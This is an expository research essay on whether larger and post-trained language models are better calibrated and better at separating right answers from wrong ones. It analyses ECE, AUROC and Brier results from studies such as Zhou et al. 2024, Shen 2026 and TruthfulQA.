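Stated penalties work only if a model takes them into account, and the small Qwen2.5 models in the October 2026 audit often passed on questions where their stated confidence was at least 90%. Researchers can avoid this problem by applying a confidence threshold themselves. Moros-Daval (2025), in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?*, applied thresholds from 0 to 100 to a LLaMA model's answers to addition problems and plotted the right, wrong and withheld answers at each threshold.

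Best guesses would also reveal some knowledge that the current grading misses. In an example from the AA-Omniscience grading instructions, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, but the response counts as declining to answer.

### The 2024 study of larger and post-trained models

The best-known evidence that newer models became less reliable uses a ratio very similar to the hallucination rate. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models from three families: ten GPT models, from the smallest GPT-3 to GPT-4; ten LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters; and twelve BLOOM models with 0.56 to 176 billion. Nine of the LLaMA and BLOOM models were post-trained versions of others in the study,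 which helped separate the effects of post-training from those of size.

There were five kinds of task:

| Task | Items | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Add numbers of up to 100 digits |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Unscramble words of 3 to 20 letters |
| Geography | 2,341 | Name the largest city within a given distance of another |
| Science | about 1,500 | Answer basic and graduate-level multiple-choice questions |
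| Transformations | 730 | Rearrange or extract information, such as the domain of an email address |

Only the geography and science items mainly test knowledge of the world. Each item came in 15 wordings. Zhou and colleagues classified all of the responses, about 4.2 million, as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant responses included refusals, admissions of ignorance and any other text that wasn't an answer to the question.

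Larger and post-trained models gave more correct answers, and post-trained ones were less sensitive to wording. But in the GPT family, incorrect answers also became much more common as avoidance fell, and GPT-4 avoided almost no questions. The LLaMA models changed in the same direction, though less sharply. Zhou and colleagues calculated incorrect answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. This share increased greatly with training compute, and post-trained models avoided far fewer questions than models without post-training. Zhou and colleagues called the tendency to answer incorrectly rather than avoid a question "ultracrepidarian", a word for giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about.

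This measure is the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate without the category for partly right answers, so it has the same weakness. It is even harder to interpret here, because the older models, such as GPT-3, mostly avoided questions by producing output that didn't count as an answer, rather than by declining questions because they were hard.

Suppose a model without post-training gives a usable answer to 50 of 100 questions, more or less at random, and gets 20 of them right. Its ratio of wrong answers to questions it didn't get right is 30/80, or 38%. Post-training then teaches it only to answer every question. It now gets 40 right and 60 wrong, so its ratio is 100%. Its accuracy and its number of errors have both doubled, although it knows no more than before and is no worse at telling what it knows from what it doesn't.

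The study's evidence on discrimination comes from question difficulty, which Zhou and colleagues estimated from how often people expected an average person to fail. Models made more mistakes on harder questions, so a model that declined when it lacked knowledge should have declined those more often. In general the models did not, so their avoidance was a poor signal of error, but this doesn't show that discrimination got worse. Avoidance correlated weakly with difficulty in only the last three GPT models (on anagrams, geography and science) and some LLaMA models. Post-trained models also replaced some of the irrelevant text with admissions of ignorance, though not consistently.

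Much of the rise in the ratio therefore probably reflects a lower threshold for answering or a better grasp of what an answer looks like. The exact share can't be determined because the study has no confidence figure for each answer. Its results are at least as consistent with unchanged or slightly better discrimination as with a decline.

The study has stronger evidence about how this affected users. A plausible wrong answer can mislead people, while irrelevant text is unlikely to. Zhou and colleagues recruited people online, mostly non-experts, to judge whether models' outputs were correct, incorrect or avoidant, or say they were unsure. According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all*, participants typically accepted 10% to 40% of wrong answers as right. They made few such mistakes only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers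 are easy to check. They could recognise hard questions, but this did not make them reject more answers.

If readers accept 25% of wrong answers, a model that goes from 30 wrong answers to 60 leaves them with 15 false beliefs instead of 7 or 8, even if its wrong answers are no more convincing than before. The article reports participants' mistakes by question difficulty, not by model size or age, so it doesn't show whether newer models' errors were harder to spot.

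### What newer models show

None of the models in the 2024 study reasoned at length before answering. In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The problem had not disappeared, but because the researchers did not sample these failures systematically, we can't tell from them whether it was getting better or worse.

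Hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience have not risen or fallen steadily. In the March 2026 figures, the rate was 38% for the November version of GPT-4o, 80% for GPT-4.1, 82% for GPT-5, 51% for GPT-5.1 and 80% for GPT-5.2, with the last three at high or maximum reasoning effort. Accuracy rose from 20% to 44% across the same five models, with one small drop along the way.

Google's models changed the most. Gemini 3 Pro got 56% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 91%. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55% right with a rate of 50%. Wrong answers fell from about 40 per hundred questions to 22, while right answers fell by less than one. If Gemini 3 Pro had declined the same number of extra questions at random, it would have lost about 11 right answers per hundred questions. The newer model must therefore have been selective about which questions it declined, unless it also had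 much more factual knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro may have been just as able to distinguish its likely right answers from its likely wrong ones, but had a much lower threshold for answering.

Gemini 4 Carbon provides stronger evidence of discrimination. About 93% of the answers it attempts are right. If it declined at random, it would also get about 93% right when answering everything, but no model has scored above 68% on version 1.1. If Carbon could match that 68% when it had to answer every question, only about 9 of the 37 answers it withheld per hundred questions would be right, and its AUROC from declining alone would be about 0.86. If it knew less than that, the AUROC would be higher. This calculation counts partly right answers as declined. GPT-4 hardly ever declined, so the same calculation would provide almost no evidence about its discrimination.

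## Why does calibration error fall as models grow?

The best-known evidence that larger models are better calibrated comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022). The paper tested four models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters and no post-training on all the multiple-choice questions in BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests. Each question listed its options as (A), (B) and so on, and the paper measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its most likely letter.

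ECE fell as models grew in almost every case, but it also depended on the prompt format. Putting five solved examples in the prompt lowered ECE. Replacing the last answer option with "none of the above" raised it, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. *BAS* (2026) also found lower ECE in larger and more accurate models, with several exceptions.

ECE can fall as models grow because they get more answers right while their stated confidence stays the same, as in the earlier example of two models whose stated confidence was always 90%. A lower ECE therefore doesn't show that larger models are better at judging how much they know.

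### Accuracy rising towards a fixed confidence

Shen's August 2026 study of small models suggests that this is most of what happens when models state their confidence as a percentage. Shen ran eleven open, post-trained models from three families on a laptop. Each model answered 1,271 grade-school science questions from ARC-Challenge and 617 questions from TruthfulQA, and Shen used another 200 from each set for recalibration. Shen used a single prompt to ask for both the letter of an option and a whole-number confidence score. The right option always came first in the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, so Shen shuffled the options before testing.

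The table gives the results before recalibration. The "predicted ECE" column shows the ECE each model would have had on ARC if its confidence had been 90% on every question, and is not from the study.

| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | Predicted ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.563 | 0.522 | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.235 | 0.492 | 0.412 | 0.495 |
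| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.150 | 0.554 | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.021 | 0.579 | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.655 | 0.129 | 0.629 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.4% | 0.546 | 0.636 | 0.531 | 0.539 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5% | 0.240 | 0.265 | 0.533 | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.142 | 0.538 | 0.401 | 0.519 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.645 | 0.516 | 0.675 | 0.489 |
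| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.174 | 0.544 | 0.541 | 0.527 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.509 | 0.262 | 0.640 |

The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both sets of questions, and it hardly changed with model size. Shen concludes that calibration improves "because accuracy climbs toward a fixed confidence level", not because larger models hedge more.

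If so, a model's ECE should equal the gap between its accuracy and that fixed level. A level of 90%, the middle of the range, predicts the ECE on ARC with an average error of about 4 points, while the ECE varies from 2 to 69 points. The prediction is furthest off for Llama 3.2 1B, which gave a usable confidence figure in only about 72% of its responses.

The prediction also fails for Qwen2.5 3B. If it had stated the same confidence as the 1.5B model, ECE would have fallen from 0.210 to about 0.125, because the 3B model was right more often. ECE rose to 0.229 instead, probably because the 3B model stated higher confidence. When a model is overconfident at every level it uses, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives 98% for the 3B model and 87% or 88% for the 1.5B model. Each model therefore seems to have its own typical confidence level, and using a single level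 for all of them is only an approximation.

Allowing each model its own confidence level makes the explanation easier to fit to one set of questions, so it needs testing on another. TruthfulQA was harder than ARC for all eleven models. If a model's confidence stays the same when the questions get harder, its ECE should rise by as much as its accuracy falls. Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy was 16 points lower on TruthfulQA than on ARC, and its ECE was 16 points higher. For Gemma 3 4B, accuracy fell by 31 points and ECE rose by 32. The two changes differed by at most 4 points for every model, so the models' average confidence barely changed on the harder questions.

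Shen also reworded the prompt for three of the models. Their median confidence on TruthfulQA was still between 90% and 95%, while their accuracy ranged from 27% to 78%.

### Low calibration error with little discrimination

The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones never exceeded 0.66, and it was close to 0.5 for all models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Within the Qwen2.5 family it rose with size, from about chance to 0.66 on ARC, so the largest model's confidence was somewhat informative. But that model's ECE would have been just as low if its confidence had been 90% on every question.

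Gemma 3 12B is the clearest case of good calibration without discrimination. It answered 89.2% of the ARC questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.068, but its AUROC was 0.509. With about 137 wrong answers, the margin of error is roughly ±0.05, so the AUROC is indistinguishable from chance. On TruthfulQA, the same model was much less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.262, but its confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.640.

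High accuracy can also make a confidence threshold look more effective than it is. Shen looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate among accepted answers below 20%, with a statistical guarantee, and found one for only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set. For Qwen2.5 14B on ARC, the threshold accepted 99.8% of the answers, and 8.1% of those were wrong, compared with 8.2% of all answers. The same model's confidence was more useful on TruthfulQA, where the threshold accepted 44% of the answers and 14% of those were wrong, compared with over 20% of all answers.

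### What a falling ECE says about the claim

ECE on ARC fell from 0.497 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.023 for the largest, mainly because accuracy rose from 34% to 92%. Stated confidence changed little, so the larger model's accuracy came close to the confidence that small models already stated. The drop in ECE therefore doesn't show that the larger model learned to attach more suitable confidence figures to its answers, or that it gained self-knowledge.

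ECE can therefore fall because a model knows more. This fits the second reading of the claim, in which confidence figures improve without separating right answers from wrong ones any better. But here they improve because more answers are correct, which is the opposite of what the claim is meant to suggest.

Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, give another example of a larger model that answers more questions correctly but whose confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. They compared five models, from Ministral 3B to GPT-4.1, using P(True) and several related signals. On MMLU, GPT-4.1 answered up to 64% of the questions correctly and Ministral up to 36%, but GPT-4.1's best AUROC was 0.62 and Ministral's was 0.72. Kapikiran and colleagues write that calibration is stable across model sizes,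 but their "Calibration-AUC" is AUROC, so their finding is about discrimination.

Researchers could report each model's average confidence, which would make it easy to check how much of an improvement in ECE comes from higher accuracy. If ECE falls by 20 points while accuracy rises by 20 points and average confidence stays the same, the model's confidence has not improved.

### When confidence also changes with size

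Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, reached a conclusion similar to Shen's without asking models for percentages. Their test contains 7,731 facts, such as the country where a particular person died. For each fact, they wrote one statement with the right answer and others with plausible wrong ones. They rescaled the model's probabilities for the whole statements to add up to one, then used the highest as the model's confidence in its answer.

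Larger models generally had higher accuracy and lower calibration error, which Kissling and colleagues measured with a version of ECE that puts equal numbers of answers in each group. They found this "concerning" because it suggests that calibration improves mainly through accuracy. A correlation alone can't establish that, but their figures allow a rough check. Between the Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 9 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 22% to 51% and calibration error fell from 0.247 to 0.114. Since this signal was overconfident, average confidence must have risen from about 46% to about 62%, only about half as much as accuracy.

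Their best-calibrated signal averaged the model's confidence over five rewordings of each statement. With this signal, calibration error was 0.036 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 0.048 for the 8-billion model. When a signal is already well calibrated in small models, increasing model size can't reduce its error much.

Kissling and colleagues also tested models on Wiki-FACTOR, where a model picks the true continuation of a passage from four options. Calibration error fell with size in the older GPT-2 and OPT families but rose in the newer Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families. The table shows the Qwen3.5 models.

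| Qwen3.5 model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 45.9% | 0.189 | 27% |
| 4B | 53.9% | 0.243 | 30% |
| 9B | 59.0% | 0.284 | 31% |

The last column is based on the assumption that the models were underconfident. They must have been, because a second signal, the gap between the top two options, is always lower than the first and had a much larger error. With four options, confidence in the top one can't be less than 25%, so these models were giving all four almost the same probability. Accuracy rose further above confidence, which stayed nearly fixed, so the Qwen3.5 models that knew more were worse calibrated.

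In a study of automated grading, by contrast, larger models stated lower confidence. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters judged whether students' science answers met a marking criterion. It concludes that scale "boosts accuracy more than calibration", because accuracy rose on all three sets of answers while calibration improved only for some confidence signals.

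For stated confidence, however, average ECE fell from 0.197 in the small models to 0.142 in the large ones. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, which can explain only about half of that fall. The rest came from average confidence dropping by about 3 points, from roughly 92% to 90%. AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.63, so the larger models' stated confidence was also slightly better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The two groups contain different model families, so size may not be the only cause.

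In the same study, however, the average ECE of the probabilities of the words "yes" and "no" rose from 0.226 to 0.242, even though accuracy increased, because the large models gave nearly every verdict a probability close to 100%. The AUROC of these probabilities still improved, from 0.57 to 0.64.

### Token probabilities before and after post-training

In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) found the same combination in 14 post-trained models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the chosen letter as the signal. More accurate models had clearly higher AUROC, with a correlation of 0.83. AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. Accuracy had no detectable correlation with ECE (−0.21), although 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate one. Shen found the reverse, with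 ECE improving greatly while AUROC stayed low.

A fixed confidence also doesn't explain the 2022 finding about models without post-training. If it did, Kadavath and colleagues should have found much better calibration on easy tasks than on hard ones, because accuracy on the easy tasks would be closer to the fixed level. Across the tasks in BIG-bench, they found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration. A post-trained version of their models was badly calibrated, but a single temperature adjustment largely corrected this on three tests.

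Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, propose an explanation for why models without post-training are well calibrated. Suppose such a model has a set of questions where it gives its most likely answer to each 70% of the time, but those answers are right on only 60% of the questions. The model could lower its training penalty (the log score) by moving some probability away from those answers, without learning any new facts. Training should remove easy errors like this, provided the model can predict its own likely answers before it starts writing. Nakkiran and colleagues prove part of the argument and conjecture the rest.

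On this account, calibration does not depend on how much a model knows. A small model that knows little can still be calibrated if its answers vary enough from one sample to the next. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on trivia, SimpleQA and two sets of mathematics problems, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured confidence by how often 50 sampled answers agreed, counting answers with the same meaning together. When models without post-training answered directly, nearly all were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. These models' calibration error did not correlate with their accuracy.

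Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. A model that gives the same answer in all 50 samples has 100% confidence, so its calibration error equals its error rate. Overconfidence cannot exceed the error rate, so its maximum falls as accuracy rises. Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error beyond the effect of this limit. When confidence is measured by agreement among samples, then, knowing more limits how overconfident a model can be but does not otherwise seem to improve its calibration.

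It is unclear why ECE fell with size in the 2022 study but not in this one. Lettered options may be part of the reason, since small models may handle the format badly, and the solved examples in the prompt did help. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) tests a different kind of calibration in long passages of text, whether the randomness of a model's writing matches its prediction error on human text. It found that this miscalibration falls with scale, but so slowly that cutting it to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data.

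### Does the explanation apply to frontier models?

Some of the leading models of 2026 also state a nearly fixed confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated more than 90% confidence in almost all its answers in the buried-evidence test described earlier. Its confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 varied its confidence more and was close to calibrated when the evidence was not buried.

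*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that stated confidence predicted which model had answered much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88% confidence and Claude Fable 5 averaged 68%, with standard deviations of only 6 and 7 points. The models were guessing an author's age, though, and may vary their confidence more on questions of fact. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found an average stated confidence of 88%, with models underconfident on easy sets of questions and overconfident on a hard one. A fixed confidence level could produce that pattern, but it cannot explain why accuracy rose strongly with confidence.

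If a frontier model's ECE is low because its accuracy is high, its ECE should rise when the problems are hard enough. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average stated probability of success was 62%, but it succeeded on only 10%, for an ECE of 0.51. Its Brier score was 0.351, hardly better than the 0.357 it would have got by stating 62% every time. Letting the model choose the problems makes it look worse, because choosing those it rates highly tends to favor ones it has overrated.

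The strongest models in ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues' *ConfidenceBench* (2026) do not fit the explanation. The test has 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some whose answers a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. On those questions, models often lowered their confidence to 25%, the rate for a random guess among four options. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence, and its accuracy rose steadily as its confidence increased. It was underconfident on all four types of question.

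Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.103. At that accuracy, a model that always states the same confidence can't score below 0.143, so Pro's confidence must have a resolution of at least 0.04. Some of this may come from recognising unanswerable questions, which is easier than spotting errors on ordinary ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, stated a confidence either near 25% or above 80% for nearly all its answers, and had the worst Brier score of the fifteen models, 0.367.

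ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that the larger model in each generation consistently had the lower Brier score, and they describe this as better calibration. But a Brier score also improves when a model answers more questions correctly, so the size of the calibration gain is unknown.

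## Do larger models separate true statements from plausible false ones better?

Calibration error depends heavily on accuracy, so it is poor evidence of whether larger models can tell true statements from plausible false ones. A more direct test is to give every model the same statements, including false ones that sound right. A model that judged by plausibility alone should score no better than chance on such a test.

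### TruthfulQA in 2021

The best-known test of this kind is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It contains 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a popular misconception, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies. For example, when asked whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack, GPT-3 answered that it can help.

Lin and colleagues tested four families of models: GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-Neo/J (an open variant of GPT-3 with different training data) and UnifiedQA, which had extra training in answering questions. In the main test, each model wrote an answer and the researchers judged whether it was true. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, did best, with 58% of its answers judged true, compared with 94% for a human participant. Within each family, the larger models were generally less truthful. The largest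 GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

The smallest GPT-3 model, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. This example also shows a weakness of the measure, which counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false. A model could therefore get a perfect score by answering "No comment" every time. Smaller models gave less informative answers, which may explain some of their lead in truthfulness.

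A multiple-choice version avoids this problem by scoring every model on the same statements. For each question, Lin and colleagues computed the probability that a model gave to each of several true and false reference answers. The score was the share of the total probability that went to the true ones. Larger models did worse here too. The GPT-Neo/J model with 6 billion parameters was 12% less truthful than the one with 125 million, and no model did significantly better than random guessing.

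Lin and colleagues' explanation was that larger models are better at learning what people write, including superstitions about broken mirrors. They called the resulting errors "imitative falsehoods", meaning false answers that are likely in the training text. If so, larger models should make fewer errors of other kinds, such as GPT-3's wrong answer to 1,241 × 123, but produce more imitative falsehoods. This explanation is very close to the view that models learn only what true statements sound like.

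### Were the questions unfair to large models?

The researchers tested questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped the ones it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without testing them. So the largest GPT-3, unlike the smaller models, faced many questions that were kept because it had failed them.

Selection like this can by itself make a large model look worse than a small one. Suppose each model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and their errors are independent. If researchers keep only the 40 questions that the large model missed, the large model scores zero and the small model still scores about 60%. The actual filter was milder, but it biased the comparison in the same direction.

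Lin and colleagues replied that they had not filtered the questions against GPT-Neo/J, yet its larger models also did worse. This is only a partial answer because GPT-Neo/J is similar enough to GPT-3 to share some of its quirks. They also reworded the questions, which hardly changed the scores.

Lin and colleagues' best evidence came from control questions. They changed one to three words in a TruthfulQA question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense with the same sentence structure. On these questions, truthfulness improved with size in every family. If the large models had failed the original questions because of odd phrasing, they should have failed many of the controls too. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that subtler weaknesses involving meaning rather than wording are harder to rule out. Still, the selection objection probably explains only part of the 2021 trend.

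### The reversal in newer families

Shen's August 2026 study included 617 TruthfulQA questions, and the models had to choose one of two to five options for each. Accuracy rose with every increase in model size in all three families.

| Model | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Resolution of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 22.4% | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.9% | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.0% | 0.039 |
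| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.2% | 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.5% | 0.095 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.8% | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.6% | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.7% | 0.022 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 23.7% | 0.000 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.2% | 0.009 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 67.1% | 0.059 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the accuracy figures. Like the earlier example of two models, it scores every option as a separate statement and assumes four options per question. The only information it uses about an option is whether the model chose it. For a model with accuracy a, the resolution is then

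¼ × (a − ¼)² + ¾ × ((1 − a)/3 − ¼)² = (a − ¼)²/3.

The highest possible value is 0.1875. By this estimate, the smallest models' choices contain almost no information about which statements are true, and Qwen2.5 14B scores about half the maximum.

Random guessing would get roughly 26% of these questions right. The smallest Qwen2.5 model got 22.4%, which Shen takes as confirmation that the misconceptions mislead weak models. That may be right, but with 617 questions the gap is only about two standard errors, and the two models with 1 billion parameters scored closer to chance.

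These results appear to be the opposite of what a model that judged only plausibility would produce. But the two studies differ in post-training and method as well as in the age of their models. Shen's models all had post-training, while most of the 2021 models had none. Shen asked for the letter of an option, whereas Lin and colleagues measured how likely each answer was as text. A model could assign a high probability to "seven years of bad luck" as a continuation and still choose the right letter.

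Lin and colleagues also doubted that making GPT-3 five times larger would dramatically improve its score, and they expected more from combining scale with better prompts or further training. The newer results are compatible with that view. They show that large post-trained models choose the truth over a common misconception more often than small post-trained ones do, but they don't show that predicting more text would have eliminated imitative falsehoods.

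### Answer order and other shortcuts

The correct answer came first in all 817 questions of Shen's original file, so a program that always answered "A" would have scored 100%. The sample items in *truthful qa formatted*, a copy of the data on Hugging Face, also list the correct answer first.

Small models often prefer a particular letter, so this flaw could inflate their scores and even make larger models look worse than small ones. After Shen shuffled the options, always answering "A" scored 24.8%. The flaw did not affect the 2021 multiple-choice results, because Lin and colleagues computed the probability of each answer separately.

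Shuffling doesn't remove clues in the answers themselves. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory get 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, slightly more than Qwen2.5 14B got. For example, several wrong answers may be variations on the same misconception, which makes the right answer the odd one out. A larger model might be better at using this clue, and its accuracy would then rise even if it knew no more about the subjects of the questions.

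Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), two of whom had worked on the original test, responded with *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a version with one true and one false answer per question. They picked the false answer by hand to express the misconception and kept it similar to the true one in format and length where they could. Accuracy on these pairs is easy to interpret because it is the AUROC calculated within each pair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best and was probably close to human performance, while all the open models they tested had room for improvement.

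Even the paired version contains some surface clues. The project *judging by the cover* removed pairs until a classifier that used only surface features was nearly at chance (AUROC 0.528), which left 476 of 790 pairs. The ranking of 14 open models was largely the same on these pairs as on the full set, so the better models probably didn't do better mainly by using clues the classifier could detect. However, the size of the gaps between models may have changed.

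*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) gives another reason for caution about the original format. It used 50 labelled examples to find a direction in a model's internal states that separates right answers from wrong ones, and used that direction to choose answers. When the examples came from TruthfulQA, accuracy on TruthfulQA was 38 to 52 percentage points higher than when choosing the most probable text. When they came from the ARC science questions, the gain on TruthfulQA was only 5 to 13 points. The paper attributes this difference to the method's need to adapt to the meaning of each task, but 50 examples might also be enough to pick up the surface clues of a particular test. The contrast between right and wrong answers did grow with model size. It rose from 8.4 times the noise in the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to 14.9 times in the one with 7 billion, and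 from 8.1 times in the Llama model with 1 billion to 11.2 times in the one with 8 billion.

### Could the models have seen the test?

TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, and every model in Shen's study came out years later, so the benchmark's questions and answers may well have been in their training data. Larger models generally memorise more of what they train on, so exposure to the test could produce the same rise with size as better knowledge would. Shuffling the options prevents a model from using a memorised answer letter, but the model could still recognise the text of the correct answer.

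Complete memorisation is unlikely, because Qwen2.5 14B still got more than a fifth of the questions wrong and scored 13 points lower than on ARC, an older benchmark that is also public. The accuracy figures alone can't rule out partial memorisation.

Web pages that debunk the same misconceptions are a less obvious kind of exposure. A model that learns from such pages that coughing won't stop a heart attack has learned a fact in the ordinary way and should get credit for it. But the debunking also makes the true answer more familiar. If "nothing happens when you smash a mirror" is now a common sentence, a model that chooses answers only by plausibility could choose it too, and the question no longer tests what its writers intended. The rise from 22.4% to 78.5% is therefore good evidence that larger models give more true answers to these questions, but weaker evidence that they do so when the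 falsehood sounds more plausible.

### Cancelling out plausibility

Instead of looking for equally plausible statements, researchers can try to subtract plausibility from the score. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, measured how probable a statement is after a prompt such as "The following statement is factually true:" and again after the same prompt with "false". Their evidence score is

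E = log P(statement after "true") − log P(statement after "false").

They divide this by the number of tokens and average it over five pairs of prompts. They then convert the average, E, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−E), assuming that half of the statements are true.

Suppose "The capital of Australia is Sydney" has an average log probability per token of −2.0 after the "true" prompt and −1.8 after the "false" one, while the same sentence with "Canberra" has −2.6 and −2.9. The Sydney sentence is more likely after either prompt, but its evidence score is −0.2, which gives a probability of 45%. The Canberra sentence scores +0.3, which gives 57%.

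The method works to the extent that familiar names and phrases raise both likelihoods equally. Srey and colleagues derive a limit on the calibration error from this. Let ε₁ and ε₀ be the errors in the two log likelihoods, compared with the true distributions of factual and non-factual statements. Only the difference ε₁ − ε₀ affects the score. If the two errors have the same mean, the same variance σ² and correlation ρ, the average squared difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). The curve that turns scores into probabilities is never steeper than ¼, so, provided the assumed share of true statements is correct,

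calibration error ≤ ¼ × √(2σ²(1 − ρ)).

The more the errors have in common, the closer this limit gets to zero, but the limit applies only to calibration. If a model cannot distinguish true statements from false ones, subtraction leaves nothing useful.

Srey and colleagues tested 12 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each with and without post-training, on about 6,000 short statements in each of eight languages. The statements covered six topics, including cities, animals and inventions. In English, the average AUROC was 0.778, compared with 0.744 for a version of P(True) that weighs "True" against "False". But the likelihood of the statement alone gave 0.725. Most of the discrimination on this set therefore requires only the likelihood of the text, which makes the set an easier test than TruthfulQA was meant to be.

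AUROC generally rose with size in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Gemma 4 was an exception, because its 4-billion-parameter model did better than the one with 12 billion. For two Qwen3.5 models, Srey and colleagues give separate figures on statements that they had set aside for testing:

| Language | AUROC, Qwen3.5 2B | AUROC, Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.839 | 0.879 |
| German | 0.774 | 0.850 |
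| Hindi | 0.514 | 0.570 |

In German, the larger model did better on all six topics. In Hindi it did better on five, but it scored below chance on statements about animals (AUROC 0.454). The comparison covers only two model sizes, and neither is large by current standards.

The study also includes a warning against relying on calibration error. Averaged over all the models, the method had a lower ECE in Hindi (0.060) than in English (0.158), but it could barely separate true statements from false ones in Hindi. The AUROC there was only 0.581, and the Brier score was 0.248, hardly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The ECE was low because the probabilities were bunched near 50% and about half of the statements were true.

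This low ECE also depends on assuming the right share of false statements. When Srey and colleagues varied that share from 10% to 90% but kept assuming an even split, ECE rose from about 0.1 to about 0.4 at the extremes. Correcting the assumption lowered ECE to as little as 0.04 but did not change AUROC.

### Resolution on biological hypotheses

Srey and colleagues report Brier scores, ECE and AUROC, but not resolution. A few recent studies report the resolution of several models on the same events. These events are not facts to recall, so the results are only indirect evidence about factual knowledge.

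Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, asked models to judge biological hypotheses, for example that a drug increases the activity of a particular gene in a cancer cell line. The model saw 2 to 16 results, some from related experiments and some irrelevant, and stated the probability that an experiment it had not seen would support the hypothesis. The test had 2,000 questions in each of three domains: the effects of drugs on cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells depend on, and links between genetic variants and traits. Half of the hypotheses were supported, so the uncertainty term is 0.25 for every model.

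The seven forecasters were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, an open 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model run both with and without reasoning, and three versions of the same Qwen3 model that the researchers had trained on this task and named Ibis0.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Miscalibration term | Resolution | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.110 | 0.025 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.083 | 0.034 | 0.704 |
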